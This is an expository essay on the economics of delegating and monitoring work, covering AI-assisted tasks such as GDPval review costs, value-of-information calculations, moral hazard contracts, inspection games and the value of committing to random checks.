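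She delegates once the AI's success rate exceeds about 66%, but the institution benefits only once the rate exceeds about 74%, so the harm is confined to rates between those figures. Misjudgement makes the harm worse. If she believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, she makes the same switch and her value to the institution falls to 4.9.

An institution that can observe checking could reward it. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort and find that more workers check and fewer do harm. The reward wouldn't lead this worker to check, because it would raise the return on checking from about 0.56 to 0.76 per unit, still less than the cost of 1. For someone so poor at finding errors, training or a different division of labour looks more promising than a bonus.

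### One clinician's X-rays

Of the 38 chest X-ray cases, the clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone got 14 and the two together got 15. Huang and colleagues report an average time per case of 172.5 for the clinician alone and 116.8 with the AI. They don't state the unit, but it is presumably seconds.

Working alone takes 55.7 seconds longer per case than reading with the AI and gives two more correct readings in 38 cases. Each extra correct reading therefore takes 55.7 × 38/2, or about 1,060 seconds of the clinician's time, which is just under 18 minutes. Working alone is better if getting a reading right instead of wrong is worth more than that, and avoiding a missed pneumonia surely is.

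The clinician could also, in principle, use the AI's output unchecked. This is better than working alone if the stakes are below about 2,190 seconds. Checking the output adds one correct reading in 38, so it is better than not checking only if the stakes are above about 4,440 seconds, and at that level the clinician does better working alone. On these figures, monitored delegation is never the best choice for this clinician.

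The figure of 116.8 is an adjusted time. The clinician spent longer on each case with the AI's output than without it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to time spent using the interface, and subtract an allowance equal to the average solo time multiplied by the share of cases in which the clinician's answer matched the AI's. They subtract nothing from the solo time, although the clinician had to enter answers then too. They also leave out the cases in which the clinician seems to have overruled a correct AI reading, 4.9% of the total, because their model doesn't allow for false alarms. Both adjustments favour reading with the AI. By the recorded times, the clinician was slower and less often right with the AI, so working alone would be the better choice whatever the stakes.

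Two cases are too few to show which way of working is better. The clinician was also told when to use the AI, so the study can't show whether clinicians choose as the model predicts. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have validated the model.

### Try the model, then redo the work if necessary

Patwardhan and colleagues use a simpler rule to estimate how much time AI could save on the professional tasks in *GDPval*. An expert asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the task from scratch. If the model takes time M, the review takes R, the expert takes H to do the task and the model's output is good enough with probability w, the expected time is

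M + R + (1 − w)H.

The same formula gives the expected cost if M, R and H are in dollars. The formula is a special case of monitored delegation in which the reviewer catches every failure (d = 1) and never rejects good work, and redoing the task always succeeds (r = q = 1). With p = w, c_del = M, m = R and k = c_own = H, monitored delegation is worth V − (M + R + (1 − w)H), and doing the task oneself is worth V − H. The stakes don't affect the choice, because the work ends up right either way and only the time differs.

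Trying the model first therefore saves time if w is greater than (M + R)/H. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes and H was 404 minutes, so the break-even win rate was 28%. The break-even win rate for saving money was 24%. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is 360 minutes per task, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have slowed the expert down.

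In April 2026, OpenAI reported a newer score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Putting it into the formula, with the same review and model times, lowers the expected time to about 175 minutes. This counts ties as successes, which is reasonable because a deliverable as good as the expert's needs no redoing. Review now takes up most of the total, so it makes sense to ask whether the expert should review at all. Under the same assumptions, review is worthwhile only if V, the difference in value between good and bad work, is greater than H + R/(1 − w). That threshold rises from about 580 minutes of the expert's time with GPT-5's score to about 1,130 with GPT-5.5's.

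A high benchmark score doesn't by itself put a model in the top band for a particular employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of AI capabilities.

#### Whether to try again

After rejecting a draft, the expert could ask the model for another instead of taking over. Patwardhan and colleagues extend the formula to any number of attempts, and as that number grows, the expected time approaches (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 this is 291 minutes, 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Each attempt takes M + R and has the same chance w of saving H, so if the first is worth making, the expert should keep asking until one succeeds. With GPT-4o, the speed falls from 0.87 times the expert's with one attempt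 to 0.46 times with unlimited attempts.

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the chance probably rises, because the expert can improve the prompt, and that later reviews take less time. But a failed attempt is evidence that the task is too hard for the model. Suppose the model succeeds 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, which still averages 39%. After one failure, there is only an 18% chance that the task is one the model can do, so a second attempt has a 14% chance of success. That is below the break-even point of 28%, so the expert should take over after the first failure.

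#### Long tasks and measured savings

The calculation also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, which understates the time spent redoing work because the models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes each, with a 53% success rate, and the other half take 708 minutes each, with a 25% success rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time spent redoing work rises from 246 minutes per task to 289. The saving from trying GPT-5 first would fall from 44 minutes per task to less than 2.

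Measured times avoid this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares experts working alone, experts working with AI and AI systems working alone on the 220 public *GDPval* tasks. Counting prompting, waiting, monitoring, review and correction, experts with AI took about 23% less time on average than experts alone. The assisted work also seems to have been better. GLM 5.2, an AI model working alone, matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. An AI judge made these comparisons and agreed with human experts in 23 of the 32 cases checked, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

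On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched or beat an assisted expert's work, it took about 84% less time than the expert. To save that much time, the delegator has to know in advance which tasks those are, so that she can give them to the model unmonitored and keep an expert involved in the rest. If she can find out only by having an expert review every deliverable, the review reduces the time saved.

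## What is monitoring worth for what it teaches?

Checking some of a delegate's work shows the delegator which tasks the delegate does well. This can improve later decisions about delegation as well as the result of the current task. The rule in the previous section counts only the benefit to the current task, so a delegator who follows it will sometimes stop checking too early.

Suppose the analyst has seen ten briefs from a new delegate, nine of them correct, and puts p at 0.9. Checking his next brief gains her 6.4 points on average but loses her 8, a net loss of 1.6. But there is an 8% chance that she finds an error, which would lower her estimate to 9/11, or 0.82. Checking would then bring a net gain of 3.6 points per brief. What she might learn from this check is therefore worth 0.08 × 3.6, or 0.29 points, for each brief he writes later. If she learns nothing about the briefs she doesn't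 check, this check is worthwhile as long as he will write at least six more.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the evidence, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. Each possible finding counts in proportion to its probability.

### How far one observation moves the estimate

The value of a check depends on how much evidence the delegator already has. Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Someone with this belief has, in effect, seen *a* successes and *b* failures. The estimated success rate, *p*, is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *a* + *b* measures the amount of evidence. Each new success adds one to *a*, and each new failure adds one to *b*.

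Two analysts both estimate p at 0.8, one from evidence equivalent to ten briefs and the other from evidence equivalent to a hundred. Each will stop checking once their estimate rises above 0.875.

| | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one success | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| After one failure | 0.727 | 0.792 |
| Successes in a row needed to pass 0.875 | 7 | 61 |
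| Chance of such a run, given the belief | 30% | About 1 in 34,000 |

One failure raises the number of successes either analyst needs by seven. These figures are for a check that always shows whether the brief was right. The check in the running example misses a fifth of faulty briefs, so a clean result is slightly weaker evidence. With that check, the first analyst needs eight clean results and the second needs nearly eighty.

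Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, made the same distinction between probability and weight. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. But more weight doesn't always mean less uncertainty. If the first analyst sees a failure, the standard deviation of her belief rises from 0.121 to 0.129 because the failure surprises her.

At p = 0.8, a check is worth making for the present brief alone, so both analysts learn from it without giving anything up. Checking in order to learn requires a sacrifice on the present brief only when p is above 0.875 or below 0.39.

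### A simulated market of delegates

*Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) builds the value of learning into a decision rule for software agents. The delegate chooses between high and low effort. The delegator sees the result, but sees the effort only if it spends resources on monitoring. It estimates the delegate's success rate both overall and at each effort level, and only monitored tasks provide evidence for the effort-level estimates.

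The benefits of monitoring in this model are that the delegator can pay according to effort and learn what effort achieves. Unlike the analyst's check, monitoring can't rescue a failing task. The delegator has five strategies.

| Strategy | What the delegator pays | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simple delegation | A fixed fee, whatever the result | The overall success rate |
| Delegation with monitoring | A fee that depends on the effort it observes, plus the price of monitoring | The success rate at that effort level |
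| Delegation without monitoring | A fee that depends on the result, set to make the desired effort the delegate's best choice | The overall success rate |
| Delegation with a reputational incentive | The same kind of fee, adjusted for what the delegate's reputation would gain or lose | The overall success rate |
| Abstaining | Nothing | Nothing |

For each candidate, the delegator works out the best contract under each strategy. It offers the contract with the highest expected utility, or abstains if no contract is worth more than abstaining.

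To decide whether monitoring is worth its price, the delegator imagines seeing one more success and one more failure at a given effort level. It updates its trust in each case and works out the expected utility of its next decision, EU+ after the success and EU− after the failure. With EU as the expected utility without the observation, Burnett and colleagues define

expected value of monitoring = |EU − max(EU+, EU−)|.

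They tested the model with 500 delegates and 40 delegators over 500 steps. The agents met in groups of ten that broke up after five steps. At every step, each agent had a 1% chance of being replaced by a new one with the same kind of behaviour. The delegator gained 12 units from a success, lost 1 from a failure and got 0 for abstaining. Monitoring took 2 units off the delegator's payoff.

Delegators limited to simple delegation, which relies on one crude estimate they could update, gained about 1.8 units per interaction. Those that used the two finer, separate estimates but couldn't monitor gained about zero, because they couldn't get the evidence needed to update them. When monitoring was also available, the average gain rose to about 2.4, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6.

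The difference between 1.8 and 2.4 includes more than the value of learning. One type of delegate in the simulation succeeds about 25% of the time with low effort and 75% with high effort. With stakes of 13 units, the extra effort is worth 6.5, while monitoring costs 2 and the extra effort costs the delegate 1. If monitoring gets such a delegate to work harder, it is worthwhile immediately, even if the delegator learns nothing. Another type succeeds about 31% of the time with low effort and only 2% with high effort, so a delegator needs experience to know when high effort is worth encouraging.

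Monitoring became less common as the delegators gained experience, but it never stopped, because about five new agents arrived at every step. Reputational incentives, which took fewer resources to influence the delegate, may also explain some of the decline.

The simulation can't show when a delegator should do the task itself, because it represents that option only as the payoff for abstaining, which is fixed at zero for everyone. A delegator that could earn 5 units by working alone would try fewer strangers and so learn less about them.

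### Testing the formula

Unlike the standard value of information, the formula takes the better of the two possible results without weighting it by its probability, and it counts only the next interaction. A success normally raises expected utility and a failure lowers it, so the better result is nearly always EU+, the expected utility after a success. The formula then measures how much a success would raise expected utility, even if it wouldn't change any decision.

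Both calculations can be applied to the analyst's three options, treating an observation as certain to show whether a brief was right.

| Belief | p | Burnett and colleagues' formula | Standard value, next brief only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the first row, the analyst will check the next brief whether this one is right or wrong, so learning the result can't improve her decision. In the third row, a failure would make her start checking. In the fourth, she has so much evidence that one failure would lower her estimate only to 0.89, and she would carry on as before.

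An average can't be greater than the largest number in it, so for the next interaction the formula never gives less than the standard value and usually gives more. But the formula looks only one interaction ahead, which makes it undervalue observations that will be useful for longer, and the two errors need not cancel. With Beta(9, 1) and 20 more briefs to come, the observation is worth at least 20 × 0.36, or about 7 points, but the formula still gives 0.91. The short horizon did less harm in the simulation, where groups lasted five steps, than it would in a long working relationship.

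*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) applies the standard calculation of the value of information to trust. The agent counts a gain from learning about a provider only if the knowledge would change its choice. This happens when its favourite turns out worse than the runner-up, or when another provider turns out better than the favourite. The agent multiplies each possible gain by its probability and adds the total to the value of using that provider. In a simulated market for information, this method beat every finalist from two years of an international competition.

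Teacy and colleagues also simplify, by assuming that one interaction reveals the provider's true quality. For the analyst with Beta(9, 1), perfect information would be worth about 1.7 points on the next brief, nearly five times as much as the single observation she can get. The full solution would follow every possible sequence of choices and results, which usually takes too much computation.

### Never delegating and never learning

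A delegator who ignores the value of information loses the most when this leads her not to delegate at all. Suppose the analyst knows little about another delegate, and her belief is Beta(1, 2), which puts p at 0.33. Giving him the brief and checking his work is worth 63 points, while writing it herself is worth 65. If she considers only today's brief, she writes it herself, learns nothing about him, and makes the same choice tomorrow. If he would in fact succeed 90% of the time, she loses 20 points on every brief.

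She would lose 2 points on a trial. There is a 47% chance that her check finds nothing wrong, which would raise her estimate to 0.43. Delegating to him with monitoring would then be worth 1.4 points more per brief than doing the work herself. The expected gain is 0.67 points for each later brief, so the trial is worthwhile if more than three will follow.

Burnett and colleagues describe how a whole society of agents can get stuck like this. Agents that are wary of strangers don't interact, so they get no evidence for trusting anyone and remain wary. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) explains that learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting" because a shopper can find out whether an apple is good only by buying it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can also choose which apple to consider next, and a problem is learnable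 if the best learner's mistakes grow more slowly than the number of apples. A delegator who turns everyone down makes a mistake with every good delegate, so her mistakes grow as fast as the number of good delegates.

A delegator who values one trial at a time may stay in the trap. Suppose the analyst's belief is Beta(2, 4), which also puts p at 0.33. One clean check would raise it to 0.388, just short of the 0.389 at which delegating with monitoring becomes worthwhile. She would write the next brief herself whatever the result, so she seems to learn nothing useful from a single trial. But two clean checks in a row would raise her estimate to 0.44. Planning to run a second trial whenever the first goes well is worthwhile if at least five more briefs will follow.

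### What it costs to learn when looking has a price

Gunes's *Strategic and Adaptive Behaviours in Trust Systems* treats choosing trustworthy partners on a budget as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The learner ordinarily sees the payoff of each choice it makes, but a delegator who doesn't check a brief may never know whether it was right, even though she still benefits if it was. In one example in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to collect the reward with monitoring switched off.

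In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a learner loses a fixed amount of reward each time it chooses to observe a payoff. Observing always makes the present step worse, but a learner that never observes learns nothing. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so a learner that values observations one at a time stops observing too early, as the analyst with Beta(2, 4) would.

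They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time and never paying to look. In the worst case, regret over n tasks grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observation is free. A rough calculation shows where the 2/3 comes from. If the delegator pays a fee c to check each of the first s tasks, her estimates will be off by about 1/√s, so she could lose about n/√s over all n tasks. The sum of fees and losses, cs + n/√s, is smallest when s is proportional to n^(2/3), and it then grows at the same rate. With a thousand times as many tasks, she should therefore check a hundred times as many, so the share she checks falls to a tenth of what it was.

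The best plan in this setting is to pay for observations at the start and then stop for good. If an observation isn't worth its fee now, it won't be worth it at the next step, because the learner will know no more and will have fewer tasks left to use it on. Krueger and colleagues propose a practical stopping rule based on how many more observations it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. The learner keeps paying only while that many observations would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. The difference between 7 and 61 successes matters to a delegator in the same way.

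Stopping monitoring for good is right only if the options stay the same. Burnett and colleagues' delegators had reason to keep monitoring because new agents kept arriving, and a delegator whose AI model is updated has a similar reason.

New kinds of task are another reason to keep checking. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models but can have only some of the answers graded. The paper's bound on regret grows with the square root of the ratio of prompts to grades, so the bound is ten times as large when one answer in a hundred is graded as when all are. The system spaces the grades evenly, which is close to the best schedule even for someone who knew all the prompts in advance. Each time, it can choose any earlier answer to grade, and it picks the one that would teach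 it most. A system that can grade only the latest answer may do far worse, because those answers may reveal nothing about the rest of the work.

Choosing what to check can matter as much as choosing how often to check. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which only one of several possible audits is informative in each episode. If there are ten audits, a learner who can see which one is informative before buying needs to spend only a tenth as much as a learner who must choose without knowing. The advantage disappears if directly verifying the outcome costs no more than an audit.

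As monitoring becomes more expensive, the best amount of it can fall suddenly. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) tests an algorithm that can pay an expert for an answer before making a prediction. The algorithm paid for an answer in 96% of rounds at a fee of 0.17, 79% at 0.51, fewer than 10% at 0.85, and only 0.1% at 8.52. At all six fees tested, its total cost was lower than that of the seven methods it was compared with.

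None of this gives a delegator a simple formula for the value of a check. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even a perfect judge of a question's immediate benefit can do arbitrarily badly if an early question changes what the learner learns later. The delegator needs at least a rough idea of how many similar tasks are coming, because she can use the same lesson on all of them.

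### Learning about the wrong behaviour

All these calculations assume that the work the delegator checks is representative of the work she doesn't check. That may be false if the delegate knows when she is checking. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) had pairs play repeated rounds of a game in which one player could pass points to the other. The experimenters quadrupled the points passed, and the second player decided how many to return. The first player learned the result immediately only in monitored rounds. When the second players knew in advance which rounds would be monitored, they cooperated in 88% of those rounds and 35% of the others.

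The first players also knew which rounds were unmonitored, yet they passed points in 83% of them and on average made no clear profit. The more cooperation they had seen in monitored rounds, the more points they passed in unmonitored ones, although they had learned only how their partners behaved when watched.

The analyst would lose a lot by making the same mistake. If a delegate got 88% of his briefs right while she was checking, she would estimate p at just above 0.875 and stop checking. If his success rate then fell to 35%, the value of delegating to him would drop from about 83 points a brief to 30, less than half of what she gets by writing the brief herself.

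She can learn more about his unwatched work if he can't tell which briefs she will check. Even then, frequent checks may make him work harder than he would unwatched. *How often should you open the door?* (Ichino and Muehlheusser, 2003) shows that an employer who wants to identify shirkers during probation shouldn't watch all the time, even if watching is free. Suppose that shirkers' dislike of working hard during probation is spread evenly from zero to half the value they all place on keeping the job. If the employer watches at least half the time, every shirker works hard and she identifies none of them. If she watches a quarter of the time, half of them shirk and she catches a quarter of those. No other rate catches more, so at least seven out of eight shirkers pass probation.

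## What changes when the delegate knows it may be watched?

If monitoring makes shirkers work hard, it hinders an employer who wants to identify them but helps a delegator who mainly wants the work done. The rules so far leave out this benefit because they treat p as fixed. If the delegate responds to the chance of a check, p depends partly on the delegator's decision.

The response matters most when the delegate would like to do less than he agreed and the delegator can't see how hard he works. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. For example, a driver whose insurance covers every loss has less reason to drive carefully. When the analyst finds a wrong figure in a brief, she can't tell from the figure whether the delegate was careless or unlucky, so she can't simply pay him for being careful.

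### Agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. The paper calls the total cost of this conflict "agency costs" and divides it into monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss.

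The homeowner's evening visits to the bedroom are a monitoring cost. The painter would bear a bonding cost if he left a deposit or bought insurance to compensate her for damage. The residual loss is what she still loses because he doesn't work exactly as she would like, after both have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile. She shouldn't try to eliminate it if the extra visits would take time worth more to her than the bad paintwork they prevent. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly, to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as looking at the work.

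### Which information should affect the delegate's pay?

A delegator who can't see effort can pay by results, but the delegate's pay then depends partly on luck, and a delegate who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing that risk. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out the best contract in this situation. In his model, the delegator announces how much she will pay for each possible result, the delegate chooses his effort, and effort and luck together produce the result.

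For a delegator who doesn't mind risk herself, the best payment s for a result x satisfies

1/U′(s) = λ + μ × f_a/f.

Here U′ is the value to the delegate of a little more money, f is the probability of the result x at the effort the delegator wants, and f_a is the rate at which that probability changes with effort. The constants λ and μ set the general level of pay and the strength of the incentive. Compared with a contract designed only to share risk, this one pays the delegate more for results that extra effort makes more likely, where f_a/f is positive, and less for results that extra effort makes less likely.

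In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed 0.25 and he would keep the machine running for 1 unit of time on average. When his effort is hidden, the best contract pays him (0.25 + 0.5x)² if the machine runs for time x, and he works only hard enough to keep it running for 0.5 units on average. Stronger incentives would get more work out of him but expose him to more risk.

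Suppose the machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't look after. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the part outside his control failed. The analyst could likewise ask whether a brief was wrong because a company published its filing late.

Holmstrom showed that an additional signal y makes possible a contract that is better for both sides if and only if y contains information about effort that the task's result x doesn't already contain. Formally, y is useless when the joint probability of x and y at effort a splits into two factors, g(x, y) × h(x, a), because effort then affects only the factor without y. Any other signal has some value, even a very noisy one, because the contract can attach a bonus to it that is small enough for the added risk to hardly matter. A pass-or-fail summary of the signal is often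 enough to improve the contract.

This is a strong claim about free information, but a delegator has to pay m for hers. Holmstrom points out that the result doesn't show how valuable a signal is, and that even observing effort perfectly may occasionally be worth almost nothing.

The result also depends on how much the delegate dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring the effort of a delegate who is indifferent to risk. Such a delegate could, in effect, buy the job by paying the delegator a fixed sum and keeping everything the work earns. He would then have every reason to work well, and he wouldn't mind that his earnings depend partly on luck. But he must be able to afford the fixed sum.

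Which signal is useful also depends on which temptation the delegator has to prevent. Holmstrom's method tests whether the delegate would gain by changing his effort slightly. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers large changes. If the danger is that a delegate won't open the filings at all, the analyst needs a signal of whether he read them, and a measure of how neatly he formats the figures may be useless.

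### How much checking does it take to deter shirking?

Suppose that doing a job properly takes effort worth 10 points to the delegate, and that he loses 40 points if the delegator finds out that he shirked. He will work if

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from shirking.

The chance of being caught must therefore be at least 10/40, or 25%. If an inspection always reveals shirking, the delegator has to inspect a quarter of the delegate's jobs, without letting him know in advance which ones. If an inspection reveals shirking only 80% of the time, she has to inspect about 31%.

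Mistaken accusations weaken the deterrent, because a delegate who may lose 40 points even when he has worked properly has less to gain by working. If inspections catch 80% of shirkers but also wrongly accuse 10% of honest workers, working reduces the chance of punishment after an inspection by only 70 percentage points. To deter a delegate who gains 10 points by shirking, the delegator then has to inspect 10/(0.7 × 40), or about 36%, of the jobs.

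An inspection can deter bad work even when it comes too late to correct it. In the earlier example, the homeowner gained nothing by looking at the bedroom on Friday night, because there was no time left to have a wall redone. But if the painter knows on Monday that she will look on Friday before paying him, the visit may well be worth making. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, its value would come from influencing control rather than correcting control.

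#### Why not punish harder and check less?

A larger penalty can replace most of the checking. Suppose an inspection uses 8 of the delegator's points and always reveals the truth. With a penalty of 40 points, inspecting a quarter of jobs uses an average of 2 points per job. With a penalty of 400, she could inspect one job in 40 and use 0.2 points per job, and with a penalty of 4,000, she could inspect one in 400 and use 0.02. Holmstrom notes that, in the extreme case, any chance of an accurate check, however small, is enough if penalties can be high enough.

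The person delegating may not need inspections if some results can come only from shirking. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a delegate who works as agreed always produces at least a certain amount, whatever his luck. A severe penalty for producing less completely deters him from shirking, and he never incurs it if he works.

In practice, the delegate can't lose more than he has. Economists call this limited liability, and often take it to mean that payments go only from the delegator to the delegate, so the worst she can do is refuse to pay him. The penalty then equals the wage, w, and she has to inspect at least g/w of the jobs, where g is his gain from shirking. If g is 10, she has to inspect at least 25% of the jobs at a wage of 40 and 50% at a wage of 20.

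The delegate can relax this limit by leaving a deposit that he forfeits if caught. With a deposit of 40 points, he stands to lose 80 in total, so the delegator can halve the inspection rate to 12.5%, which saves her 1 point per job. An honest delegate gets his deposit back.

Inspection mistakes make very large penalties unattractive even to a delegate who could pay them. In the example where inspections condemn 10% of honest workers, the delegator can inspect less often as the penalty rises, so an honest worker's average loss stays at about 1.4 points per job. With a penalty of 40, he loses 40 points about once in 28 jobs, and with a penalty of 4,000, he loses 4,000 about once in 2,800. Many people would refuse the larger penalty or ask for much higher pay.

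Extreme penalties for small offences can also encourage large ones. If the analyst punishes a skipped filing as severely as an invented brief, a delegate who has skipped one filing faces no greater penalty for inventing the rest of the brief.

### What if the delegate can't rely on the delegator's policy?

So far the delegate has known how often the delegator will inspect. If he doesn't know and has no reason to believe what she tells him, each has to choose based on what the other is likely to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

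Suppose the job's output is worth 60 points to the delegator if the delegate works and nothing if he shirks. Working takes effort that he would give up 10 points to avoid. She pays him 40 unless an inspection, which costs her 8, shows that he shirked. She learns the output's value only after paying him, so she can't base his wage on it.

| | Delegate works | Delegate shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator inspects | She gets 12, he gets 30 | She loses 8, he gets 0 |
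| Delegator doesn't inspect | She gets 20, he gets 30 | She loses 40, he gets 40 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If she always inspects, he works, but then she would rather save the 8 points by not inspecting. If she never inspects, he shirks, but then she would rather inspect. In the only equilibrium, both choose unpredictably, she between inspecting and not inspecting, and he between working and shirking.

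Let x be the probability that she inspects. The delegate gets 30 points by working and an average of 40(1 − x) by shirking, and these are equal when x is 0.25. Let s be the probability that he shirks. An inspection saves her the 40-point wage if he has shirked, so it saves her 40s points on average. It costs her 8 points, so she breaks even when s is 0.2.

In equilibrium, she inspects a quarter of the jobs and he shirks on a fifth of them. If he shirked more often, she would want to inspect every time, and he would regret shirking. If she inspected more than a quarter of the jobs, he would always work, and she would regret inspecting. The equilibrium can also describe a large group of delegates in which one in five shirks, so nobody has to decide by tossing a coin.

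Each side's behaviour is determined by the other side's payoffs, which has some surprising consequences.

| | She inspects | He shirks | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 25% | 20% | 8 |
| Effort costs him 20 instead of 10 | 50% | 20% | 8 |
| Inspection costs her 4 instead of 8 | 25% | 10% | 14 |
| Output is worth 120 instead of 60 | 25% | 20% | 56 |

If the work becomes more unpleasant, the delegate has more reason to shirk, but the delegator inspects more often, so he shirks no more than before. If inspections become cheaper, she inspects no more often than before, and the benefit comes from his shirking less.

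Doubling the value of the output changes neither side's behaviour in this game, because an inspection can only save the wage. When p was fixed, higher stakes gave the analyst a reason to check more reliable delegates, because a check could rescue a faulty brief.

If the delegate worked without any inspection, the delegator would gain 20 points per job. In equilibrium she gains 8. Of the 12 points she loses, 2 go on inspections and the other 10 are what Jensen and Meckling call residual loss. The delegate gets 30 points either way, so he gains nothing from being able to shirk.

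### The value of a promise to check

Now suppose the delegator announces a binding commitment to inspect 26% of the jobs, and the delegate believes her. He would average 29.6 points by shirking and gets 30 by working, so he works every time. She gains 20 points per job and spends about 2 on inspections, leaving her nearly 18.

Commitment more than doubles her gain, from 8 to about 18, even though she inspects at almost the same rate as before. Without commitment, the delegate has to shirk sometimes, because otherwise she would have no reason to inspect. Once she has committed, she inspects even though she expects to find nothing wrong.

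Game theorists use the term "inspector leadership" when an inspector commits in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies this for an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period, as in arms control. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would follow in equilibrium anyway, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better as a result. But someone who can count the inspections will know when they have run out.

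Commitment is also valuable when nobody behaves randomly. Suppose the delegate chooses a share e of full effort, from 0 to 1, which costs him 10e² points and produces output worth 60e. The delegator chooses how thoroughly to check, on a scale t from 0 to 1, which costs her 8t². She pays him 40 points minus a deduction of 40t(1 − e), which grows when he puts in less effort or she checks more thoroughly.

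If each takes the other's choice as given, she settles on a thoroughness of 0.42, he puts in 83% of full effort, and she gets about 11.4 points. If she can commit to a thoroughness of 0.5, he puts in full effort and she gets 18 points.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once the delegate has done the work, an inspection takes 8 points and brings the delegator nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. But if delegates find out that she skips inspections and stop believing her, her gain falls by about 10 points on every later job. Skipping an inspection therefore leaves her worse off if she has many more jobs to hand out and delegates are likely to notice. Holmstrom suggests that firms keep their unwritten promises about monitoring for a similar reason, because they care about their reputation among workers. A delegator who hires only once has to commit herself in some other way, such as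 letting a public lottery choose which jobs to inspect or paying someone else to do the inspections.

### Why a good record doesn't show that checking is unnecessary

After a year of committed inspections, the delegator would find that every job she had inspected was done properly. If she used this record to estimate p at 1 and applied the rule for monitoring with a fixed p, she would conclude that she should stop inspecting. The delegate would then shirk, and the delegator would go from gaining 18 points per job to losing 40. An outsider reviewing her budget could easily make the same mistake, because inspections that deter all shirking have no violations to find.

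The analyst faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose her delegate gets 90% of his briefs right when he works carefully and 50% when he skims the filings. Skimming saves him effort worth 3.2 points, and he loses 40 points if she finds a fault in his brief. Her check still detects 80% of faulty briefs and never flags a correct one.

Skimming makes a brief 40 percentage points more likely to be faulty, so when she checks a brief, skimming raises his chance of being caught by 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percentage points. If she checks a quarter of his briefs, skimming adds 0.25 × 0.32 × 40 = 3.2 points to his expected penalty, which is just enough to keep him careful.

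If p were fixed at 0.9, each check would lose the analyst 1.6 points on average, as before. Checking a quarter of the briefs therefore directly reduces her average gain per brief by 0.4 points, but here it also keeps p at 0.9.

| Analyst's policy | p | Average value per brief |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.50 | 45 |
| Check a random quarter | 0.90 | 84.6 |
| Check every brief | 0.90 | 83.4 |
| Write it herself | | 65 |

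The table leaves out any part of the delegate's penalty that goes to the analyst. It also doesn't show that even a careful delegate loses an average of 0.8 points per brief in penalties for honest mistakes, because the analyst judges the brief and can't see his effort. She may have to pay him more to make up for this loss.

Trust thus depends partly on the checking policy. A delegator who estimates p from past work needs to know whether the delegate expected to be checked when he did it. She also has to ask how he would behave under each policy she is considering, which she can't learn from more observations under the old one.

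### Choosing the pay and the inspections together

The delegator can also reduce shirking by offering a larger reward for success. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) combines rewards with inspections. The delegator asks for a particular action, promises a payment if the task succeeds, and commits to a random inspection policy. If the task succeeds, she can withhold the payment only if an inspection shows that the delegate took a different action.

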